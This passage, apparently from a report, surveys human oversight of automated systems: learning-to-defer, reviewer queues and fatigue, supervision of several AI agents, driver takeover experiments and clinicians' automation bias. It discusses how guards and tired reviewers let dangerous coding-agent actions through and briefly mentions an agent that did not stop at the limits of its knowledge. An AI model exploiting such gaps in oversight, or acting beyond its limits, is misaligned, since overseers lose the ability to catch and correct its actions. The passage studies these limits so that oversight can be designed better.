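In this example, road conditions determine when the driver has to act. In many other systems, a machine-learning model selects the cases a person will see. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes one way to do this, called selective prediction, in which the system may reject a case for a fixed penalty instead of predicting an answer. It typically rejects the cases where it is most uncertain. The idea goes back at least to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should withhold an answer.

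Learning to defer, which *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) traces to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, also takes the person's abilities into account. For each case, either the model or the person decides. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the usual training objective, which counts the person's errors on the cases that the system defers and the model's errors on those it keeps. The system makes this total as small as possible by deferring a case when

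P(person wrong on this case) < P(machine wrong on this case)

If the method also accounts for the person's time, the advantage must be large enough to justify using that time. For example, selective prediction may hand a blurred X-ray to a radiologist simply because the model is unsure, whereas learning to defer should do so only if radiologists tend to read blurred X-rays better than the model does. Developers can learn whether they do only from radiologists' answers on such images.

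Both methods tend to leave people with unusually hard cases, so a person's average error rate is the wrong basis for predicting the result. Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases, defers 5% of them to reviewers and gets 1% of the other 9,500 wrong, making 95 errors. The reviewers' error rate on a normal mix of cases is 5%, so a planner expects another 25 errors in the 500 deferred cases, or 120 in total. But if the reviewers get 30% of the deferred cases wrong, they make 150 errors, and the total is 245, more than twice the prediction, even though the planner measured both error rates correctly.

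*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) shows how large this effect may be, using photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Many of the photographs contain no animal because heat or wind triggered the camera. On a balanced set of images, individual volunteers had judged correctly whether there was an animal 96.1% of the time, and the AI model was right 97.2% of the time. The researchers set the system to defer the 1% of images on which a person seemed most likely to help, then showed 80 deferred images to each of 198 people recruited online. With no information from the model, these people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

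The fall from 96% to 58% somewhat overstates the effect of selection. The two figures come from different groups, volunteers and online participants, and the researchers chose the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half. A comparison within the 80 images avoids both problems. Participants who had not seen the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the images the model classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong. The images on which human help mattered most were therefore also harder for people, who did no better than chance on them.

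A person's accuracy on the same hard cases may change when the system announces that it is deferring. In the Serengeti experiment, this announcement raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because participants concentrated harder. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a less welcome change among 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them. For some conditions, the AI gave a prediction, and for others, it displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

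On the conditions that the AI was likely to get wrong, clinicians working without it missed 31% of needed treatments. When the AI deferred on these conditions, they missed 42%. Unnecessary treatments hardly changed, at 40% and 41%. The clinicians had ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not mean that the patient lacked the condition, but some may still have taken it that way. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could account for part of the rise. Still, the result is a good reason not to evaluate such systems as developers usually do, by using people's answers without AI to predict how they will handle deferred cases.

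Deferral can still help when people do badly, as long as the machine would do worse on the same cases. In the earlier example, reviewers get 30% of the 500 deferred cases wrong, which is 150 errors. If the machine would get 40% of them wrong, it would make 200 errors there and 295 in total, so deferral prevents 50. If it would get only 20% wrong, deferral adds 50. The break-even point is a machine error rate of 30% on the deferred cases, whatever either side's average across all cases. Developers can find out whether deferral helps by recording the machine's withheld answers and checking a sample of deferred cases against the truth.

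The comparison should also weight errors by their harm. Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat acute breathing failure may be worse than treating it unnecessarily. If so, a deferral system could hurt patients even if it leaves the total number of errors unchanged.

### Waiting for a reviewer

These calculations assume that a reviewer is free whenever the system defers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) criticises the research on deferral for treating a person's attention as a fixed penalty per case. A hospital department or a fraud team has a fixed number of people, so each case sent to them delays the cases behind it.

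Suppose, as an illustration, that one reviewer clears 20 escalations an hour on average, receives 15 and should answer each within ten minutes. The reviewer is busy for three quarters of the time, which looks comfortable. The simplest model of a queue, known as M/M/1, assumes that cases arrive at random, that the time per case varies randomly around its average (following an exponential distribution), and that one person takes them in order. The share of cases still unanswered after a given time is then

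P(late) = exp(−(service rate − arrival rate) × time)

The rates differ by 5 cases an hour, and ten minutes is a sixth of an hour, so the result is exp(−0.83), or about 43%. An average case takes 12 minutes from arrival to answer, although the review takes only three. The table shows how quickly delays grow as the same reviewer receives more cases.

| Escalations per hour | Share of time busy | Average time to an answer | Answers later than ten minutes |
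| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25% | 4 min | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 6 min | 19% |
| 15 | 75% | 12 min | 43% |
| 18 | 90% | 30 min | 72% |

If 20 or more escalations arrive an hour, the queue grows without limit. To keep late answers below 5%, the reviewer could receive only about two an hour and would have nothing to review for nine tenths of the shift. An employer may well regard that as overstaffing.

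Waits in a real queue may be shorter or longer than this. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people reviewing AI-written drafts and allows review times to follow any distribution. The wait then depends on how much review times vary as well as on how busy the reviewer is. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average wait before a review would fall from nine minutes to four and a half. But escalations may not arrive independently. A faulty update or an unfamiliar situation can affect many cases at once, so that a week's worth of difficult decisions arrives in an afternoon.

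Hard cases also lengthen the queue because they usually take longer to review. If the planner measured three minutes per ordinary case but deferred cases take four, the reviewer can clear only 15 an hour. Cases arrive at the same rate, so the queue never reaches a stable average length. Even at three minutes per case, the reviewer would answer only 57% of cases on time. If 30% of those answers were wrong and late answers counted as failures, the reviewer would fail on 1 − 0.57 × 0.70, or about 60%, of all escalations.

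Wang and Rachev calculated the best policy for a system that can observe its own queue. Under this policy, the system hands over more cases when the machine becomes less reliable and fewer as the queue grows, accepting more machine errors in return for faster answers. They also proved that, beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no policy can meet a given safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. Reviewers are most likely to be overwhelmed when the machine is performing badly and their help is needed most.

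Their policy minimises expected cost, with delays and errors converted into money, and it may well be the best use of a small team. But it conflicts with any specification that requires a person to review every case above a fixed level of risk. On a busy day, the machine would decide some of these cases itself, so the specification should state the backlog at which this happens.

The consequences of a late answer depend on what the system does in the meantime. *SARC* (2026), a framework for specifying the limits of AI agents, requires a stated period for each kind of escalation during which the action remains reversible, and a bound on the wait for a person that fits within that period. If the wait exceeds the bound, the system refuses the action. According to the paper, "Escalation without a bound is not human oversight; it is deferred autonomy". Under such a rule, the 43% of late cases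 in the example would be delayed or abandoned, whereas without it the system could act on them before anyone had looked at them.

### How many agents one person can supervise

An overseer of several robots or software agents is in much the same position as the reviewer with a queue. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple estimate of fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It uses the neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction effort, which is roughly how long the person must then spend on it:

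Fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

Suppose a coding agent works alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of its user's time. Fan-out is 12 divided by 3, so one user can run four agents. The user would be busy every minute of the day, and the agents would have to take turns perfectly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives an example in which two coding agents need input from the same person at the same moment, one of them to learn which time zone defines a business day. A question that an agent could have answered itself may delay one that only the person can answer.

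If both times in the four-agent example vary randomly, as in the queue model, an agent waits about three minutes on average before the user gets to it. On average, only 2.4 of the four agents are working at any moment, compared with three under perfect timing. The user is still free for a fifth of the time because no agent needs anything. Adding another agent would use some of this free time and raise the average number working to 2.7, but the average wait would rise to almost five minutes.

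This may explain why researchers disagree about whether the formula overestimates or underestimates how many robots one person can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematics and simulation and found that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as the fan-out estimate. A simulated operator, however, can use every spare moment and never forgets what a robot was doing. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested the two most common fan-out models in a study and found that both overestimated the number.

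Olsen and Goodrich expected interaction effort to increase with the number of robots, partly because people can hold only a few of them in mind. Perkins and colleagues add that neglect time does not separate how long a robot can manage on its own from how long its operator believes it can. An anxious operator checks too early and wastes attention, and an overconfident one checks too late. Much of interaction effort is thinking, which an observer cannot time directly, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, calculated it from measured fan-out and the time that robots were active.

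Fan-out was designed to measure how much work a team gets done. In Olsen and Goodrich's simplest example, a neglected robot reaches an obstacle, stops and waits, which wastes time but does no damage. Grigorev's agent did not stop when it reached the limits of what it knew. When overseeing such an agent, the neglect time should end when the agent could first do something irreversible, which may be long before its work becomes noticeably worse. Adding the fifth agent in the example increases output, but it also leaves all five unattended for longer when they need help.

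### A reviewer who gets tired

The reviewer in the queue model works as well on the hundredth case as on the first. Zhang and colleagues instead used a curve in which accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines as the person handles more cases. In one of their settings, the reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. Their system counts the cases it has already deferred and bases each deferral on both this count and the difficulty of the next case. On tests made from four image collections, it outperformed deferral methods that ignore tiredness. However, the reviewers were simulated, and the shape of their accuracy curve came from psychological research, not from people doing these tasks.

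Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the same idea to approving AI agents' actions. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Most were commands and file changes by coding agents, and Turan deliberately included many difficult ones. A guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, and escalated those at or above a threshold to a reviewer. Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard allowed them or because the reviewer missed them.

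The reviewer, simulated with a formula, caught every dangerous action until it reached its capacity, a set number of reviews. Each further review lowered its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. The table gives the results for three capacities.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if every action is escalated |
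| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest policy in every case was to escalate 64–72% of the actions. The reviewer's limits alone were enough to change the recommendation. Before adding tiredness to the model, Turan had calculated that escalating nearly everything would minimize losses, given that a missed catastrophe was 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

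Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to anyone's behaviour. The simulated reviewer can only get worse with practice and never recovers, so the advantage of escalating less is largely built into the model. A person who took a break after every 20 approvals might do much better, and one who was careless from the start would do worse, so the percentages can't be used to decide how much a real team should escalate.

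The labels are also uncertain, because they are one person's judgments. Three language models playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about the same actions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The result also depends on the guard recognising some of the safe actions. Even at its most tired, the simulated reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so leaving out actions at random would only let more dangerous ones through. Escalating less helps when the actions left out are mostly harmless and would have tired the reviewer before a dangerous one arrived. A team with a poor guard therefore cannot solve its problem just by asking for fewer approvals. Even with a good guard, a team needs to know how quickly its own reviewers tire. It could estimate this from records of their approvals or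 from a study like the one Turan proposes, with real people in place of the formula.

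## Experiments on drivers who take over from automation

Estimating how often a driver will respond too late requires response times from real people. Universities and carmakers have collected them in well over a hundred experiments. In most of these, a simulator or a test car drives itself while the participant reads, watches a video or answers email. A takeover request sounds a set number of seconds before the car would reach a hazard. Researchers record how soon the participant responds and how well he or she controls the car afterwards.

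### An accident behind the car in front

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues used a BMW simulator in which the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 kilometres an hour. Their 32 participants were BMW employees with an average age of 28. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked them to take over, and gave them a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved into the middle lane, revealing an accident in the participant's own lane. The takeover request sounded at the same moment, either five or seven seconds before the car would have crashed. A second group drove the same route manually and got no warning. The table gives averages for the drivers with usable data, 28 with automation and 13 without.

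| | 5 s before the accident | 7 s before the accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First braking after the request | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First steering after the request | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Peak acceleration, after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Participants with seven seconds started to act about a second later than those with five. They spent part of the extra time deciding and part on the manoeuvre, and fewer of them braked. Three participants with five seconds made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before moving into the middle lane, although they could not have known it was empty without checking.

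Peak acceleration shows how hard a driver swerved or braked, and it was two to three times as high after automation as in manual driving. The benefit of the two extra seconds is less certain, because the difference between 6.8 and 5.7 could easily be due to chance in groups this small. More time does not seem to make up fully for not having watched the road. After their first response, the drivers taking over from automation with seven seconds had more time left than the manual drivers with five seconds, yet they still swerved or braked about twice as hard. The manual drivers already knew what was around them, although that group had only five people.

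### Takeover times across experiments

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, which researchers usually identify by a turn of the wheel of more than 2 degrees or a press of more than 10% on the brake pedal. It relies partly on *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) for typical takeover times. That meta-analysis collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

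The range is so wide partly because drivers had very different tasks in different experiments. In one of the fastest experiments, participants braked at the sight of a bright red stop sign in 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or a vibration. They took longer when they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

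Dense traffic also slowed drivers in an experiment by Körber and colleagues, as summarised by Liang and colleagues. Young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. Talking on the phone added only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds.

Takeover times typically have a long tail of late responses, as in the earlier barrier example. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median, which gives a rough measure of the skew. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, that ratio implies a log standard deviation of 0.48, and a mean of 2.72 seconds implies a median of 2.4. Both the median and the spread are close to those assumed in the barrier example. With the figures from the meta-analysis, about 15% of drivers would need more than four seconds and between 1% and 2% more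 than seven. However, these figures are averages across studies and don't describe the drivers of any particular car. They also measure only the time until the driver starts to act, and the car may not be safe until later.

### Taking over without a hazard

Most takeovers on real roads should be routine, such as when a car approaches its motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied such takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Their 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, sat in a stationary Jaguar while a simulator showed them travelling along a motorway at 70 miles (113 kilometres) an hour in moderate traffic. On one drive they monitored the system, and on another they read a newspaper. From time to time, an icon flashed and a voice asked them to resume control, with no hazard ahead and no deadline.

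Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from automation, and their responses were slower and more variable when they had been reading. At about 110 km/h, the slowest driver would have covered 800 metres before taking over, and a car following the UN's ten-second rule could have begun to stop long before then. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a comparison with earlier research in which drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than those under pressure.

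In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warned against using experiments on emergencies to set lead times for routine handovers. A lead time of seven seconds could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly, which may be acceptable when they are avoiding a crash but otherwise endangers others. This prediction about the quality of control is reasonable, and the high accelerations in the BMW simulator support it. But Eriksson and Stanton's own participants were in no hurry, so their takeover times cannot show how a rushed handover would have gone.

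A driver who takes 25.7 seconds to respond may not have needed that long, since someone who sees no danger may finish reading a paragraph first. Measured takeover times therefore mix drivers' ability to take over with their motivation to do so, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the two. Emergency experiments can instead understate the time drivers need, because a driver with only a few seconds will grab the wheel before understanding the scene.

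The time drivers take therefore depends on the time they are given. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, included in the review by Liang and colleagues, participants took an average of 2.1 seconds when they had three seconds to respond, 3.0 when they had seven, and 3.5 when they had eleven. This complicates the earlier formula for lateness, because an engineer who measures takeover times when drivers have fifteen seconds and applies them to a car that gives five will probably predict too many late responses and too few bad ones.

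### When a driver has really taken over

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete, so two experiments can report different takeover times for identical behaviour. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*. Thirty measured the time until the driver switched the automation off, 25 the time until the first manoeuvre, and 14 the time until a hand returned to the wheel or a foot to the pedal. The papers that used the first manoeuvre also set different thresholds for it, from a quarter of a degree of steering to ten degrees.

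The first touch of the wheel is an especially poor sign of readiness. Liang and colleagues leave it out of their definition because the time drivers take to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes from one situation to another, so it seems to be mostly a reflex. The time to the first deliberate manoeuvre does change with the traffic and the driver's previous activity, so it probably reflects some understanding of the scene. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026), participants had five seconds' warning, and timing stopped when they pressed a button marked "takeover". This measures how fast people notice a request. Pressing a button requires even less understanding of the scene than touching the wheel, and a driver could do it without looking up.

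Awareness of the surrounding traffic seems to take much longer to recover. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) brings together experiments with different lead times. Drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. In another experiment, they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. These figures come from different laboratories and describe how much notice drivers received rather than when their awareness returned. Still, they suggest that a driver can start steering well before knowing what is in the next lane. At that stage, the driver could already meet the UN regulation's conditions for a completed handover.

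Researchers judge the quality of control by the car's movements after the takeover. Common measures are the shortest time to a collision, peak acceleration, how much the car wanders within its lane, and how often the driver reverses the steering. These measures can conflict, so an experiment that reports only one can make a bad takeover look good. For example, a driver who brakes as hard as possible keeps a long time to collision with the obstacle ahead, but may be hit from behind.

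### How much time is enough

Liang and colleagues list eleven experiments that led to recommendations for how much time drivers should have to take over, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. For ten of them, they subtracted the takeover time, which averaged 2.65 seconds, from the recommended time. The remainder, which they call the takeover buffer, averaged 6.0 seconds. By this estimate, the driver first acts less than a third of the way through the time that a good takeover needs. The buffer gives the driver time to finish the manoeuvre and some margin for a slow start.

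The 6.0-second average is less reliable than it looks. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended time was the longest or only one tested, so the researchers had little basis for recommending a longer one. One experiment's buffer of almost twelve seconds also raises the average, which would be 5.3 seconds without it.

The experiments also had different aims. Li and colleagues tried buffers of three to six seconds and found that four was the shortest that kept collisions below the rate they had set in advance. Yin and Pan asked older people, who preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15. But drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed warning time suits everyone and favour one that adapts to the driver.

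Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues came closer to measuring a success rate in *Measuring the Transition Window in Conditional Automation*. They put 40 drivers aged 21 to 65 in a large motion simulator at the University of Iowa, with a system that drove through traffic jams at 22 miles (35 kilometres) an hour. Meanwhile, the participants sorted email on a phone and earned more the better they did it. The system asked them twelve times to steer around a stopped vehicle or roadworks. They had 7.5 seconds to take over the first time. This window shortened after each success and lengthened after each failure, but never beyond 7.5 seconds. To succeed, a driver had to respond at least 4.6 seconds before a collision, a threshold the researchers took from a comparison group that had watched the road.

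Most participants ended with a window of between four and five seconds, but the 85th percentile was about 6.5 seconds. Participants with their eyes on the road usually succeeded however short the window was, while those looking down at the phone succeeded only about half the time overall, and 82% of the time when they had 7 to 7.5 seconds.

A specification needs figures like that 82%, but this one has limitations. The obstacle became visible 15 seconds before a collision, so drivers who were looking up could see it before the request sounded, and their results provide little evidence about how people respond to requests. The longest windows also came mostly at the start or after a failure, so the length of the window is confounded with practice and individual ability. No driver had more than 7.5 seconds, so we don't know how long the remaining drivers would have needed. The 82% rate is also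 low for a system whose maker tells people they may read their email.

### When no request comes

All these drivers had a signal, but a driver supervising a Level 2 car often has none. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) separate responses that the system prompts from those it does not. They also distinguish a silent failure, in which the system malfunctions without warning, from a limitation that the manual describes, such as an inability to detect objects in the lane. The distinction matters legally for the manufacturer, but in both cases the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

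Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested such a limitation with 106 Volvo employees on a test track in Sweden. Each sat at the wheel of a car that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour, following another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The car ahead then swerved around a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, leaving the participant about three seconds to steer or brake.

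In the first of three experiments, 30 participants received only a brief instruction to supervise, and the car stopped by itself for an object in the road. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the object appeared. In the other two experiments, which had 76 participants, the car did not respond to the object. The researchers gave these participants fuller instructions and reminded them whenever they looked away for too long. Sixty of them were also told in training beforehand that the system did not detect objects in the road. The reminders kept people's eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the object while looking at it.

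Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Among the 60 who had the training, nine of the 30 with this requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it. Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed videos of the same drives and found that the requirement did not make people steer earlier. A third of those who crashed had no hand on the wheel at the moment of impact, and only about half had begun to steer. Many of the drivers had shown surprise more than seven seconds before reaching the object, when they glimpsed it from the top of a rise before the car in front hid it again.

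Afterwards, most of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. All 21 reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation. None of the 26 drivers who reported low trust crashed. Drivers gave these ratings after the event, so one who had just hit a garbage bag may have reported high trust partly to explain why. But the ratings fit the videos, in which high-trust drivers were later to put their hands on the wheel and to steer. Half an hour of smooth driving seems to have outweighed their classroom instruction. In the second experiment, five of the 16 participants hit the garbage bag even though the car had drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared.

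The hands-on rule may still help in other situations. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another study in which drivers who had ignored visual reminders and then had to hold the wheel coped better when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. A driver holding the wheel can feel it turn the wrong way but can't feel a garbage bag ahead. More than two thirds of the drivers in the experiment avoided the object, so the role is not impossible, but a system that relied on them would still have failed more than one time in four.

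A more recent simulator experiment, described in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), had similar results. People supervising a hands-off system made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than people driving by hand. Their eyes were slower to find the hazard in only one case, a pedestrian who in the end did not step out, and the researchers thought this difference might be due to chance. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed. A supervisor who is waiting to see what the car will do is less likely to act that early.

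Some takeover requests come too late for drivers to act on. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports track tests of two real Level 2 cars. When the cars reached the limits of their steering, one issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Drivers in the meta-analysis took almost five times as long just to begin a manoeuvre.

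### From the laboratory to the road

The participants in these experiments differ from ordinary drivers in ways that mostly make them look better at taking over. They know someone is watching them. Many work for carmakers, as in the BMW and Volvo experiments. They have usually practised a takeover or heard that one may come, and they often go through several in an hour. Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have learned to glance up in anticipation.

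The sessions are also short. In *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (2025), trials lasted three to five minutes, and participants had four or eight seconds to take over. A commuter may use such a system for months before the first urgent request, and none of these experiments reproduces that wait. Even half an hour on the Volvo track was enough for some people to doze off or stop watching.

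Researchers have begun to test drivers who are not alert. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), participants lay back in a simulator, and some were allowed to sleep. The system raised the seat and gave them 30 seconds to take over before the car stopped by itself. That is about twice the longest time that Liang and colleagues found recommended for drivers who are awake.

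Simulators may also distort behaviour in the other direction, because nobody can get hurt in one. A participant might finish an email that a driver on a real motorway would drop. *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals* (2026) gives a similar reason for using Level 2 cars on public roads, where the uncertainty and danger are real. However, the study aimed to recognise a driver's state from wearable sensors, not to time takeovers in an emergency.

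The largest set of times from real cars in Liang and colleagues' review covers 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis, where almost all the studies used simulators. Manufacturers usually have trained staff drive the cars they are testing, with instructions to watch for errors and nothing else to do, so the difference doesn't show that people are faster on the road. The lower average shows how quickly a prepared driver can take over, but it is probably a poor guide to how quickly a customer who has been reading would do so.

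## Experiments on people who check AI advice and AI agents

In most controlled studies, people who had minutes to check an AI's work let through between a quarter and two thirds of the errors that researchers gave them to find. A driver who takes over too late may have run out of time, but a doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply to a patient usually has minutes, and so does a user deciding whether an agent may send a file. These results suggest that a specification can't safely rely on people to catch errors just because the work can wait.

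### Long watches and rare errors

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could keep watch effectively. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this (published in 1948) with a blank dial whose pointer moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two. Participants watched it for two hours and pressed a key at each double jump, which happened twelve times every half hour, or about once in 150 steps. They missed roughly 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, and did only slightly worse after that. Bainbridge's warning that visual attention lasts about half an hour draws on this line of research.

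People who check AI output rarely have to stare at a dial, and a later experiment is closer to what they do. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background, much as an airport screener looks for a weapon in a suitcase. Participants decided when to stop looking. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Because tools were rare, they gave up sooner, even though they had time to keep looking.

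A more reliable system may affect its reviewers in the same way. Suppose they miss errors at the same rates as Wolfe's participants missed tools. If the system gets 100 of every 1,000 outputs wrong, 16 errors get through. If its developers reduce the number of wrong outputs to 10, 3 get through. The improvement is worthwhile, but reviewers now miss 30% of errors instead of 16%. A planner who had tested them on a set in which half the outputs were wrong would have expected fewer than one of the 10 errors to get through.

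### Ability and willingness

A reviewer can let an error through because it looks correct, or because it looks a little odd but not odd enough to object to. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating the two with signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed partly for radar. A hit is an objection to a wrong output, and a false alarm is an objection to a correct one. The theory turns the two rates into a measure of ability, called sensitivity or d′, and a measure of reluctance to object, called response bias or c:

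d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. A positive c means the reviewer tends to let outputs pass.

For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and no bias objects to 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of correct ones. If 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, this reviewer catches about 8 of them but also objects to 157 correct outputs, so only one objection in twenty is justified. With the same skill and diligence, the reviewer could minimize total mistakes by objecting much less often, but would then catch only about 10% of the errors.

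That threshold is sensible only if a missed error does no more harm than a needless objection. If it does 99 times as much harm, the original threshold is the best one again. The organisation can influence this choice through what it punishes. A reviewer who is criticised for every delay but never for a missed error will learn to let things pass. Wolfe's group later found that making targets rare mainly changed people's willingness to report one and had little effect on their ability to tell images with a target from images without one.

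The distinction affects what an employer should do about missed errors. Training people to recognise errors helps little if they already have doubts but don't voice them, and telling people to be stricter produces more false alarms if they can't tell good output from bad. To show which problem reviewers have, a study must report what they did with correct outputs as well as wrong ones, and many studies of clinicians do not.

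### Doctors given wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, the researchers chose a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and led the radiologists to believe that it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by the radiologists' experience.

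| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of those mammograms. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so a test with only correct suggestions would not have revealed the gap between the groups.

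The fall from about 80% may overstate the harm done by bad advice. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test the same radiologists without AI, and correct suggestions may have raised their scores above what they would have achieved alone. On the other hand, almost a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, so the radiologists had more reason to become suspicious than users of a reliable product would.

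In another mammography experiment, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes and found that they looked at these cancers less often and for a shorter time. Reluctance to contradict the AI therefore can't fully explain the drop, because the readers also gathered less of the evidence that would have justified contradicting it.

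Doctors might handle AI advice better if they knew how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers.

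Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). These averages cover all six cases, although both groups had sound advice on three of them. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases where they appeared, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. Using ChatGPT was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it at all.

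Twelve minutes per case and 20 hours of training were therefore not enough. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI advice raised the chance of a correct decision about tenfold (presumably measured in odds), while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without AI. A test made up mostly of planted errors can't show whether such a tool helps overall, because that depends on how often the tool is right.

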